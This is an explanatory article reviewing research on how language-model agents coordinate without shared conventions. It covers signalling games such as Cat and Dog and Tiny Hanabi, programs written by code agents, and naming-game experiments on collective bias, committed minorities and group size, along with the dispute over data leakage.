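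GPT-5.2 also tended to turn on the light for either animal when it signalled, but it removed the wall in about 75% of cases. Its copies averaged 4.50.

### Smaller models and newer ones

Two fairly small open models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, made the safe choice in both roles. As Alice they removed the wall, and as Bob they stopped when the light was their only information. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which has roughly 70 times as many parameters as Qwen3-14B, did much worse. The small models needed their written reasoning to find the safe choice, and they chose much worse when Hayler and colleagues turned it off.

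Small size is not enough, however, as GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 at low reasoning effort to 0.86 at high effort. Hayler and colleagues found that smaller models that reasoned for longer were more likely to invent a shared convention and assume their partner would follow it. Three newer frontier models changed in the opposite direction. The table shows how often each removed the wall when playing Alice. In nearly all other cases they used the light.

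| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2, even at high effort. Newer models are therefore not reliably more careful.

Hayler and colleagues later repeated the cross-play test with four models, two of them newer than those in the original test. Each score in the next table is an average over five games.

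| Alice | Bob: Grok 4.5 | Bob: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Bob: DeepSeek V3.2 | Bob: GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1 | 3 | 7 | −1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 2 | −1 | 6 |

The twelve pairings of different models averaged 2.9. Each pairing played only five games, so the individual scores are rough, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored exactly 5 in all 20 of its games as Alice, which is possible only by removing the wall. Gemini 3 Pro had relied on the light, so a partner that had learned to read its signals would have faced a different convention with the newer model. When both models received a coordination-friendly definition, a short text of general coordination principles, all 16 pairings scored 5.

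### Changing the partner and the wording

Signalling makes more sense if the partner is likely to think the same way, so Hayler and colleagues added a note telling each model that its partner was an identical instance of itself in the other role. With the note, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5% of cases, down from about 75%, and otherwise turned on the light whichever animal it saw. When Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think saw a dog, they removed the wall about half the time, down from over 95%. They also guessed more often when playing Bob.

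The models evidently expected a copy to share their idea of what was natural. That expectation justifies signalling only if a model gives the light the same meaning whether it plays Alice or Bob and whichever animal it sees. GPT-5.2 didn't do this, so the note made it more confident without making its signals easier to interpret. In Ballestero and colleagues' naming tasks, by contrast, the same kind of information slightly raised agreement between copies. Two copies can both say "Paris" just by sharing a default, but Alice and Bob need a code that covers both animals and both states of the light.

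Rewording the game without changing the payoffs also changed the models' choices. When Alice could choose a red or a blue light instead of "on" or "off", the GPT models removed the wall more often, but Qwen3-14B and OLMo removed it less often. Translating the rules into German made Qwen3-14B more likely to stop the game as Alice. Two agents might well see different wordings of the same game, for example if they use the same website in different languages.

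### Programs that play both roles

A code agent receives only the rules and writes a Python program containing a strategy for Alice and another for Bob. The researchers can then pair the Alice from one program with the Bob from another. Five models each wrote six programs, with these average scores in Cat and Dog:

| Model | Program with itself | With another program by the same model | With other models' programs |
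|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Average | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |

A program that removes the wall scores 5 when paired with itself, so the first column shows that nearly all the programs relied on the light. The average of −0.51 in the last column corresponds to a p of about 0.47, which means that programs from different labs read the light the same way about as often as they would by chance.

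GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro almost always wrote programs that matched their own earlier ones, but they scored lowest with other labs' programs, so having a consistent default helped them only when they were paired with their own programs. The middle column is the least certain because it comes from three pairings per model. One or two different choices could have changed the sign of Claude's figure.

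### Alphabetical order, zeros and ones

The code agents often justified their choice by alphabetical order. They listed the animals as cat and dog, listed the light's states as "on" and "off", and matched the first with the first. Others treated the light as a binary digit, with "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, which makes "off" the first state and gives it to the cat. Both rules seem objective, but they give opposite codes:

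| Rule | Animals | Light | "On" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Alphabetical", as the agents applied it | cat, dog | on, off | cat |
| Binary | cat, dog | off (0), on (1) | dog |
| Actual dictionary order | cat, dog | off, on | dog |
| "On" first, with German animal names | Hund, Katze | on, off | dog |

The agents who put "on" first weren't using alphabetical order, since "off" comes before "on" in a dictionary. If they had sorted both lists correctly, they would have agreed with the binary group. Even when applied correctly, alphabetical order depends on the language. Cat comes before dog in English, but in German dog (*Hund*) comes before cat (*Katze*). An agent reading English and one reading German could both put "on" first, sort the animals alphabetically, and still misread every signal.

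### Letters and numbers

Alphabetical order worked very well in another game, a variant of Tiny Hanabi. Each of two players holds a card numbered 1 or 2. The first player plays A, B or C, and the second sees that letter before choosing one of their own. If both play B, they earn a safe 8. The first player can instead use A and C to show which card they hold. This earns 10 if the second player interprets the letter correctly and nothing otherwise, so it beats the safe choice only when the probability of a correct interpretation is above 0.8.

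The code agents met this condition, although it is stricter than the one in Cat and Dog. Programs from different models averaged 9.53, with complete failures in only 3% of games. Most used or expected A for card 1 and C for card 2. Letters and numbers each have a familiar first member, unlike cats and dogs or the states of a light. Traditional methods that ignore labels would have scored only 8 here, so relying on an unspoken convention can be the right choice if other agents share it. Text agents were less successful, and copies of GPT-5.2 and of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged just under 8.

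The same habit caused failures in the original Tiny Hanabi, where the payoffs are less regular. The only way to earn 10 every time is to play A with card 2 and C with card 1. GPT-5.2 worked this out in one recorded case. Claude Opus 4.5 instead chose A for card 1 and B for card 2, calling the code "natural" and "memorable", although that code earns at most 9 on average. Programs from different models averaged 6.48, less than they would have earned by always playing B.

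### A red arrow against one hundredth of a point

Hayler and colleagues built two further games to test this conflict directly. In one, two players must choose the same lever. One lever pays 1.01, slightly more than the others, and a different one has a big red arrow next to it. Two levers therefore stand out, whereas in the lever game of Hu and colleagues only the lever with a different payoff did.

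If the lever with the arrow has a payoff of 1, the extra 0.01 from the higher-payoff lever hardly affects which choice is better, so a player should choose the arrow if slightly more than half of possible partners would do so, and the higher payoff otherwise. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff, so they would never match. The other models sometimes chose the arrow and sometimes the higher payoff.

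The second game combines the conflict with a signal. Alice learns which of four numbered columns is active and picks a row from A to D. Bob sees the row and picks a column, and they score only if that column is active. In row A, column 1 is worth 1 and column 3 is worth 1.01, and the other rows offer similar choices. Bob has to decide whether A stands for 1, following alphabetical order, or for 3, which has the higher payoff. Claude used the alphabetical code in three of six runs, so even its own programs often disagreed with each other.

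### Nine games and their failure rates

The main set contained six games besides Cat and Dog and the two versions of Tiny Hanabi. The next table shows the rate of serious failures in each. In most games, a serious failure is a score of 0 or less. The first two columns of figures are for copies of one text agent, and the last is for programs written by different models.

| Game | What the players must do | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 | Programs by different models |
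|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | recognize that no code is shared | 53% | 9% | 51% |
| Ad-hoc conventions | build a code over ten rounds | 4% | 16% | 39% |
| Ad-hoc, scrambled signals | do so when Alice can't see what Bob sees | 8% | 14% | 28% |
| Tiny Hanabi | find the only perfect code | 23% | 10% | 31% |
| Tiny Hanabi, symmetric | choose between two codes and a safe option | 21% | 20% | 3% |
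| Brittle Bridge | take turns crossing | 14% | 10% | 18% |
| Narrow Tunnel | let one player pass first | 0% | 2% | 17% |
| Matrix Game | pick the same focal point in a large table | 34% | 22% | 7% |
| Permuted Levers | match when each player sees different numbers | 2% | 2% | 12% |

The programs often failed because they used reasonable-looking but incompatible rules. For the ad-hoc game, Grok 4.1 Fast used the prompt's order for the signals, so a square meant blue and a circle meant red. Gemini 3 Pro sorted the signals alphabetically, which put the circle first and gave the opposite code. Each program could score 100 over ten rounds when paired with itself, but the two together would score −100 because neither had a way to correct a misreading.

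The tunnel has room for only one player in the middle. GPT-5.2 gave priority to the player heading right, while Claude Opus 4.5 made that player wait. If GPT's program heads right and Claude's heads left, both try to enter and neither can move. If they swap ends, both wait. Hayler and colleagues point to a video of two Waymo cars that hesitated similarly at a narrow passage.

Meaning was more helpful in Hint-Guess, another game, where one player shows a card to help the other find a target card. Text agents did about as well as people, usually by showing the same card or a similar one. Most code agents ignored similarity between cards and invented codes based on each card's position in a sorted list. Text agents occasionally did this too. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a card identical to the target, Grok 4.1 Fast worked out that the card was second in Claude's sorted hand and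 guessed the second card in its own.

In a small version of Hanabi, Gemini 3 Pro gave a hint that touched one useful card and one useless one. GPT-5.2 assumed that a cooperative partner would never hint at a useless card, so it played the useless card and ended the game with a score of 0. Mixed teams don't always do this badly. In full-size Hanabi, *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) found preliminary evidence that teams of Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini score between the 14.9 and 11.3 that the two models achieve when playing with their own copies.

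### What causes the failures

Hayler and colleagues suggest several causes: the models may not understand the coordination problem, may not notice that they share no convention, or may reason poorly about how the partner will read a signal. They also found the models strongly averse to giving up the 5 points. The researchers say their experiments do not separate these causes.

Researchers could learn more by asking each model, before it moves, how likely its partner is to read the light correctly. A model that answers 95% is overconfident about its partner, while one that answers 50% and signals anyway has recognized the uncertainty but failed to act on it, perhaps to avoid the cost of the wall.

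*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, shows that code agents can do much better. Newer models had two hours to write, run and revise their programs, whereas the earlier agents had written theirs in one go. The games were harder and included Overcooked V2, in which two cooks prepare orders together. In one kitchen where the cooks have to form a convention as they play, agents trained through ordinary self-play averaged 145 with their training partners and −81 with agents from other runs. Programs by GPT-6 Astra averaged 161 with themselves and 155 with Astra's other programs. Programs by different models also worked well together, especially those by Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

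Chirra and colleagues did not retest Cat and Dog, and they changed the models, the games and the way of working all at once. But GPT-5.6 Sol was tested in both studies. As a text agent, it removed the wall in at most 11% of cases, yet its Overcooked programs cooperated well with one another, so greater capability is unlikely to be the whole explanation. An additional test suggested that repeated revision was essential for consistently good results. Fable 5.1 also wrote alternative partners to test its programs against, which is one way to estimate p before relying on a convention.

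Some conventions are still hard to guess. Chirra and colleagues paired Fable 5.1's Hanabi programs with a bot that follows conventions used by human players, and the pairs averaged 14.87 out of 25. When Fable first received a written description of those conventions, the average rose to 20.25, close to the 21.05 the bot scores with itself.

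## Twenty-four copies settle on a name, and the dispute over why

Agents that haven't been told their partners' conventions can still arrive at a shared one by playing repeatedly. Researchers study this with the naming game, in which agents meet in pairs, try to produce the same name and remember their recent rounds. No agent sees what the whole group is doing, yet groups of people who play the game in laboratories can settle on one name.

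In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) tried the game with groups of 24 copies of a language model. At each step, a program drew two agents at random and asked each to choose from a list of ten letters, shuffled separately for each agent. Both gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed its last five rounds, with both players' choices and the points.

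These rewards depended only on the pair, not on agreement across the group. The prompt described a 100-round game with a single "Player 2", so the agents had no indication that there was a group.

Agents choosing at random would match once in ten meetings and lose 35 points per meeting on average. Matches were rare at first. Several letters then became nearly equally common, until one quickly became dominant. In groups of Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all the agents were using the same letter by about round 15. A round is long enough for each agent to play at least once on average. Groups of the older Llama 2 70B also agreed on a letter, but more slowly.

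### One agent's first three rounds

In a simpler version with only two letters, Q and M, Flint Ashery and colleagues measured how Llama 3.1 chose after each likely opening. With an empty memory, it chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. After a match, it repeated its letter 99.4% of the time, and after a mismatch, it switched to its partner's letter 97.3% of the time.

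Both habits amount to copying the last partner, which alone would never lead to consensus. Two agents that matched on Q would stay with Q, and two that chose different letters would swap them, so the number of agents using each letter would never change. Agreement must come from later rounds, when agents have met several partners and no longer just copy the most recent one.

By the third round, Llama 3.1 no longer treats the two letters alike. The next table pairs each history with a version in which Q and M are swapped. If the model had no preference, the two percentages in each row would be equal.

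| First two rounds | Chooses M next | Mirror image | Chooses Q next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched on M twice | 99.9% | Matched on Q twice | 98.9% |
| Matched on Q, then played Q and met M | 93.6% | Matched on M, then played M and met Q | 84.1% |
| Played M and met Q, then played Q and met M | 84.8% | Played Q and met M, then played M and met Q | 45.1% |
| Played Q and met M, then matched on M | 100% | Played M and met Q, then matched on Q | 99.6% |

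The biggest difference appears among agents that failed twice. Each has tried both letters once and met one partner who used M and one who used Q, so its history gives it little reason to favour either. But an agent chooses M 84.8% of the time if its last partner used M, and chooses Q only 45.1% of the time if its last partner used Q.

Averaged over all eight histories, the model now chooses M 56.3% of the time. Agents that failed twice account for nearly four fifths of M's lead. The lead then grows because agents that use M are more likely to match, and agents that match nearly always repeat their choice. All 40 groups finished on M.

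Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias, a group's tendency to settle on one of several equivalent options more often than its members' first choices predict. They say it can arise among agents with no individual preference. That is true of first choices, but each agent already favors M after certain histories, so a developer could find the preference by testing a single agent on invented histories. With two letters and five remembered rounds, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 full histories to try.

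In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) use records of this kind for four models to simulate very large groups. In earlier tests, such simulations closely matched groups in which a model made every choice.

The bias doesn't seem to require post-training. Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 before post-training, using two random strings as names. The model chose one of the strings 50.6% of the time at first and 63% of the time in the second round. However, it did not follow the rule of repeating after a match and switching after a mismatch. After matching on the less popular string, it repeated that string only 47% of the time. Post-training may therefore matter more for how well a model adapts to its partners than for whether it develops a preference.

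### Which letters win

When Llama 3 agents could choose from the whole alphabet, their groups settled on A. They needed little negotiation because individual agents overwhelmingly chose A before they had any history.

The main experiment left A out of its ten letters. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 showed a significant preference in their first choices, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 did not. Yet in all four models, some letters, including ones that had been less popular at the start, won much more often than others. The winning letters differed from model to model.

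With only Q and M, every model's first choices were close to even, but the final results were not:

| Model | First choices that were M | Groups finishing on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

Claude's result is weak evidence of a collective bias, because a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time if both letters were equally likely. The strength of the bias depends on the names. Groups of Llama 3 always chose X over Y and Alice over Bob, but they chose F over J in only 24 of 40 runs, which could easily be chance.

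### How many agents it takes to change the name

To test how firmly a group holds its convention, Flint Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with matches on one letter. They then added a committed minority, agents that always used the other letter regardless of what the rest did. The table shows the smallest number of committed agents that changed the convention.

| Model | Group size | To replace Q with M | To replace M with Q |
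|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (13%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

Passaro and colleagues compare this range with a tipping point of 25% in experiments with human groups and 10% to 40% in theoretical models. Claude's tipping point is close to the human one in both directions. In the three Llama models, M is easier to introduce than to remove.

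A single committed agent among 48 can hardly ever account for most of the interactions another agent remembers. It probably succeeds because ordinary Llama 3 agents sometimes drop Q after one mismatch, and M then spreads from them. Groups of Llama 3.1 abandoned Q without any committed agents. This may start with occasional switches to M, which the model chose about 1% of the time in the third round even after two matches on Q. After two matches on M, it chose Q only 0.1% of the time.

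At the other extreme, Llama 2 agents kept choosing M until about 70% of their partners were using Q. They may not have kept track of their partners' choices, since in a separate comprehension test Llama 2 was the worst of the four models at counting how often it had chosen a letter.

The comparison between models is rough because the Llama 3 groups were twice as large as the others and had a memory of three rounds instead of five, and each of their results comes from only three runs. But later work confirms that the direction of the change matters. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) found that when groups of a DeepSeek model chose between two words for emotions, a committed minority of 3% was enough for a change in one direction, while the reverse needed more than 63%.

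In these experiments, any agent could meet any other, but Passaro and colleagues placed 10,000 simulated agents on networks where each could only play with its neighbours. On the most uneven network, a few hubs had many neighbours and about half of the agents had only four or five. To change the convention there, committed agents needed to make up a median of 3% of the population when placed on the hubs, 16% when placed at random, and 35% when placed where they had the fewest neighbours. A company trying to protect a group of agents from takeover would therefore need to know which agents the others talk to most.

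### The objection that models have read about the game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the experiment shows groups forming conventions spontaneously. They first object to a rule in the simulation code. In the classic naming game, two agents that match on a name discard all their other names, which makes further matches on it more likely. Barrie and Törnberg argue that if the code does this too, a model picking the same name again is a trivial result.

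*Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that groups of 150 agents following such a rule usually ended up with a single word. The prompt gives a model one agent's list of words and asks whether to add a word that another agent has sent. If the model answers yes, both agents discard everything except that word. The prompt mentions no game, partner or points, and nothing tells the model to match anyone.

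Even this rule doesn't guarantee agreement. At the lowest temperature, Microsoft's Phi-3 output "yes" for only about three quarters of the words already on its list. Its agents accumulated more than 30 words each and had not agreed after 175,000 interactions.

But the rule can't explain everything Flint Ashery and colleagues observed. Groups of Llama 3.1 switched from Q to M on their own, which they could not have done if matching on Q had left an agent with no other letter to choose.

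Barrie and Törnberg's main objection is data leakage, which occurs when a test resembles something in a model's training data. That data probably includes papers about coordination games, and the models may be reproducing what those papers describe. A group that did this could look exactly like one that had developed a convention on its own.

Barrie and Törnberg tested whether models recognize the game by showing the prompt to 14 of them, ten times each. They asked whether it resembled a known theory, what to do after a success and how the game would end. Most models recognized a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted that everyone would end up making the same choice.

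Replacing the letters with unusual symbols probably wouldn't hide the structure of the game. Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a game that no model can have read about, or looking inside models for signs that they recognize the game, though they say it is unclear how well the second would work. They also point out that a similar problem arises with people, since economics students, who have studied such games, are more likely than others to reach the outcomes theory predicts.

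### The authors' reply

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, asked eight models whether the prompt described one opponent or a whole population. All eight said one opponent every time. The advice to repeat a successful choice makes sense with a single opponent, but it could keep a group from agreeing. If the first pair to match kept Q forever and the second kept M forever, the group would stay divided.

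The authors also argue that if the models were repeating a memorized result, they would ignore a committed minority, and groups of Llama 3.1 would not have abandoned a convention that was working. The literature on coordination games gives no reason to prefer M to Q, so recognizing the game doesn't explain the collective bias.

The reply is convincing against the claim that models have memorized the outcome, but less convincing against the claim that they have learned a strategy. An agent that had read advice to follow its recent partners would help a group reach consensus and would also adopt the name used by a large enough minority. The experiment cannot distinguish this agent from one that works out the same strategy during the game. Either way, the group's final choice would depend on who met whom and on how the model responds to particular names.

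### Agreement from the first interaction

A later experiment shows how easily shared defaults can be mistaken for a new convention. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested 12 open models that can run on a single consumer graphics card. The benchmark, SILICA, includes a naming game with 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five rounds. It counts a convention as formed when at least 95% of the last 50 interactions match.

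Ten of the 12 models formed conventions in at least 90% of their runs. Six did so after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the test could detect a convention. In the five of these for which Bin Tareaf kept full records, all of the first 20 interactions matched. The agents agreed before most of them had any history to learn from, and they always agreed on the first name in the list.

Unlike Flint Ashery and colleagues, Bin Tareaf showed every agent the same list of names in the same order. The program also counted any reply it couldn't parse as a vote for the first name. The agents might therefore have appeared to agree because they preferred the same name, because they tended to pick the first one listed, as models did with the Nottingham questions, or because their replies couldn't be parsed.

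Bin Tareaf then gave each agent its own list order and replaced unreadable replies with a random name. The five models that had agreed instantly now needed 75 to 129 interactions, and Google's Gemma 2 went from 130 to 250. They still settled on the same names, so they shared a favourite, but the original set-up had hidden the negotiation needed to agree on it. Both changes came at once, so the result doesn't show how much of the delay came from the list order alone.

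Two models responded differently. Qwen2.5-7B agreed in only two of three runs and took at least 14 times as long as before. R1-Distill, the only model in the test trained specially for reasoning, agreed as quickly as before but on E instead of A, so its first convention had apparently depended on the list.

A shared favourite also helps explain the models' speed. In the classic naming game, where simple programmed agents have no favourites, consensus took a median of 2,076 interactions. The fastest language models reached consensus about 28 times faster, even with shuffled lists.

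In SILICA, Bin Tareaf also asked models separately whether they recognized the game, and their answers did not predict how they behaved. Small changes to the prompt mattered much more. Phi-3 formed conventions in 90% of runs when a sentence described its persona, but in none when a table gave the same information. Llama 3.1 8B normally formed no convention, but always did when its persona was self-interested.

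The tipping points in SILICA also differ from the 21% to 25% range that Bin Tareaf cites for people. Two models changed convention with a committed minority of 20%, and five needed 30% or more. Two others kept their convention even when 40% of the group was committed to another name. If these tests also used the fixed list, the minority may have had to overcome a preference for the name listed first as well as the group's history.

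### Groups that start without a favourite

If agents have no shared favourite and see shuffled lists, any agreement has to come from playing. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, came close to these conditions with Gemini 2.0 Flash. They first asked the model 2,000 times to pick one of ten letters, without any history, and the answers were close to uniform. They then ran 432 games in which each of 16 agents played only with three neighbours.

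In the typical game, at most three letters were still in use after about 200 interactions. The rule that best predicted the agents' choices was to pick the letter that recent partners had used most often. It did better than a rule based on which letters had earned the agent the most points.

The prompt stated that the task was a coordination game, so the agents didn't need to recognize it as one. They used the history of the game to choose among ten equally popular letters, because knowing the type of game wasn't enough to single one out.

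Other models used the history in much the same way. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert showed 240 histories from the games to Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini. Claude chose the same letter as Gemini in 95% of cases and GPT-4o-mini did so in 94%, compared with 10% expected by chance. Agents from different labs may therefore learn conventions in a similar way even when they have no default in common.

In networks with tight clusters, each cluster could settle on its own letter, so the whole group did not always agree. Agents linking two clusters matched less often than the others. A longer memory could also reduce matching. In the less clustered networks, partners matched 99.6% of the time by the end if agents remembered two rounds, but only 85% if they remembered ten, apparently because agents kept using letters from old rounds that their neighbours had already given up.

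### What survives of each claim

Flint Ashery and colleagues are right that groups of models can turn local matches into a shared convention. The games with Gemini are the best evidence, because the agents began without a favourite and had no list order to follow. They are also right, at least for the Llama models, that a group can prefer a name its members didn't prefer at first. SILICA's instant agreement doesn't undermine either result, because Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists and checked the agents' first choices.

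Barrie and Törnberg are right that models know this kind of game and may be using a strategy they have read about, and no experiment here rules that out. SILICA also supports their broader warning that a consensus is weak evidence of how it formed. Bin Tareaf at first took the instant agreement as a sign that the models were retrieving a convention instead of negotiating one, and changed that interpretation only after shuffling the lists.

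*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) examines whether the result counts as a social norm. By its definition, agents must maintain a norm by rewarding or penalizing one another, and similar groups must be able to settle on different norms. The paper concludes that the naming game meets both conditions, but meets the second only weakly because some names win so often. The groups that always chose A from the whole alphabet would presumably fail the second condition.

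They also point out that the experimenters supplied the reason to match by awarding points for it. In ordinary use, goals are often vague or conflicting. A company might tell its purchasing agent to "get a good deal", while the agent's training also inclines it to help the supplier's agent. The agent has no score to show which matters more, so the naming game offers little guidance on what conventions a market of such agents would form.

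## Group size and which word wins

Most of the naming-game groups described so far had 24 members or fewer, but a company may run many more copies of a model. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) varied group size to see whether it affects the convention. They used four models released in 2024 and early 2025: Alibaba's QwQ-32B (a Qwen model), Microsoft's Phi-4, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Each group consisted of copies of one model, and the agents chose between two words. The points and the five-round memory were the same as in the earlier experiment by Flint Ashery and colleagues.

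The eleven word pairs, such as "her" and "his" or "short" and "tall", come from a benchmark for social stereotypes. The game gave the words no context, so a group that settles on "his" as a label is not expressing an opinion about men.

### Simulating ten thousand agents

Asking a model for every choice becomes impractical in large groups. In a group of 10,000, a round of 10,000 meetings takes 20,000 answers, and a game could last 1,000 rounds. Flint and colleagues instead recorded how each model responds to every history an agent could remember.

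With two words, there are 1,024 histories of five meetings, and the shorter ones bring the total to 1,365. For each one, the researchers wrote the prompt an agent would see and read off the scores that the model gave the two words as its next output. If the scores are w₁ and w₂, the probability of the first word is

P₁ = e^(w₁/T) / (e^(w₁/T) + e^(w₂/T)),

where T is the temperature, here 0.5. A simulated agent looks up its history in the resulting table, draws a word with the listed probability and adds the meeting to its memory. If it already remembers five meetings, it drops the oldest.

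In the 2025 preprint of the same paper, Flint and colleagues compared this shortcut with live models. They asked Phi-4 for 1,000 live answers to each of 64 three-meeting histories. The live answers differed significantly from the table for four histories, about as many as chance would produce. Whole groups of live agents also chose each word about as often as simulated groups did, although this check covered only three combinations of model and word pair.

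### Preferences amplified, created and reversed

Flint and colleagues first simulated groups of 24, running each combination of model and word pair 1,000 times. They compared the groups' final choices with what an agent says before it has any history. GPT-4o and Llama both provide examples of three different effects:

| Word pair | First choices of single agents | What groups of 24 favour |
|---|---|---|
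| American, Mexican | lean towards "Mexican" | "Mexican", more strongly |
| White, African | no preference | "African" |
| straight, gay | lean towards "straight" | "gay" |

The first effect, amplification, also occurs in the classic naming game if its simple programmed agents have a fixed preference for one word. Creating or reversing a preference requires agents whose preference depends on what they remember. For example, agents might lean towards "straight" at first but switch to "gay" after a mismatch more readily than they switch back.

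Llama groups nearly always chose the same word from a given pair, while GPT-4o groups showed only mild preferences at this size. Qwen agents were close to neutral at first, but their groups' preferences ranged from weak to strong. Phi-4 came closest to the classic game but departed from it strongly in five of the eleven pairs.

Groups of different models could also favour opposite words. Single agents of all four models had nearly the same tendency when choosing between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi-4 groups converged on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups converged on "his". No one could have predicted this split from the models' first answers alone.

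### How large a group must be before the winner is certain

In larger groups, the favoured word wins more often. These are the results for GPT-4o choosing between "White" and "African":

| Agents | Groups that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Each combination of model and word pair has a threshold group size above which every group that reaches agreement settles on the same word. Two agents are enough when Llama chooses between "short" and "tall", but when Qwen chooses between "Black" and "White", chance still affects which word wins in groups of nearly 10,000.

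Size can also change which word a group favours. Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appears only in groups of six or more, so an experimenter who tested only pairs would have missed it.

A few groups never agreed. Large Llama groups kept using both words when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more", although small ones agreed. Some small Qwen groups failed to agree on "husband" or "wife", but large ones did agree.

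These patterns held when Flint and colleagues changed the temperature, the length of memory and the balance between rewards and penalties. When agents also gave brief reasons for their choices, groups still developed preferences that their members lacked, and these preferences still grew stronger with group size. The researchers have not yet established whether reversals also occur when agents give reasons.

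### Why luck stops mattering

In a small group, a few early choices can decide the outcome. If 24 agents each choose between two words at random, the share choosing either word typically differs from 50% by about 10 percentage points. With 10,000 agents, it typically differs by half a percentage point. A very large group therefore starts from almost the same split every time and develops in almost the same way.

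Flint and colleagues describe this with a mean-field theory, which replaces individual agents with the average behaviour of an infinitely large group. Let x_k be the share of agents whose memory is in state k, and let P_k(i, j) be the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting one in state j. Then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ P_k(i, j).

The first term counts agents leaving state k, and the double sum counts those arriving. The equation is deterministic, so a group that starts with empty memories can follow only one path.

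A word's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the group would settle into a stable consensus on that word if chance played no part. When all memories are empty, the group starts in the winning word's basin. In a small group, random choices can move it into the other word's basin, but in a large group they are too weak to do so.

According to the preprint's analysis, consensus on either "her" or "his" is stable in all four models. The models evidently split because the same starting point falls in the range that leads to "her" for two of them and in the range that leads to "his" for the other two. With "straight" and "gay", only consensus on "gay" is stable for Llama, and even a small departure from consensus on "straight" tends to grow. With "less" and "more", neither consensus is stable for Llama, which explains why its large groups keep using both words.

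### Networks and memory

In these simulations, any agent could meet any other. Passaro and colleagues used the same probability tables to simulate networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents, where each agent met only its neighbours. In 42 combinations of model and word pair, every group reached consensus on every network, and in 40 of these the same word won most of the time on all networks.

Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. When any two of its agents could meet and they chose between "she" and "he", "she" won in 95% of groups of 1,000 and in all larger groups. When each agent had four fixed neighbours, "he" won in 71% of groups of 1,000, 95% of groups of 10,000 and all groups of 100,000. The winner was more predictable in larger groups on both networks, but it was a different word on each.

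Sparse connections usually slowed agreement. With four neighbours per agent, Qwen groups took 1.3 to 12.2 times as long to agree as when any agent could meet any other. With 16 neighbours, they took at most 1.8 times as long.

Fixed neighbours could also help groups agree. Llama groups of 1,000 or more never agreed on "young" or "old" when everyone could meet, but always did when each agent had the same four neighbours throughout. Groups failed to agree when Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the connections before every meeting, so agreement depended on neighbours building up a shared history. With "more" and "less", only a tenth of groups of 1,000 agreed on the same fixed network, and no larger group did.

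The effect of a longer memory depends on the network too. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert ran games with 16 Gemini agents and extended the agents' memory from two meetings to ten. In networks without tight clusters, this increased the time a group took to settle from 419 meetings to 615. In clustered networks, it cut that time from 926 meetings to 190, because each cluster kept its own letter. On both kinds of network, a longer memory left more letters in use.

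A group can be divided in this way even when most meetings succeed. Sixteen agents with three neighbours each have 24 connections. If half the group uses Q, the other half uses M, and only two connections join the halves, 22 of the 24 neighbouring pairs (92%) still match. In the clustered networks, neighbours matched 89% to 94% of the time at the end, depending on memory.

Sampling temperature can also determine whether a group agrees, at least under the different rules used by De Nobili and colleagues. Their Phi-3 agents failed to agree at the lowest temperature but agreed at high temperatures, apparently because each agent accumulated far fewer words. Llama 3.1 8B agents, by contrast, took longer to agree as the temperature rose.

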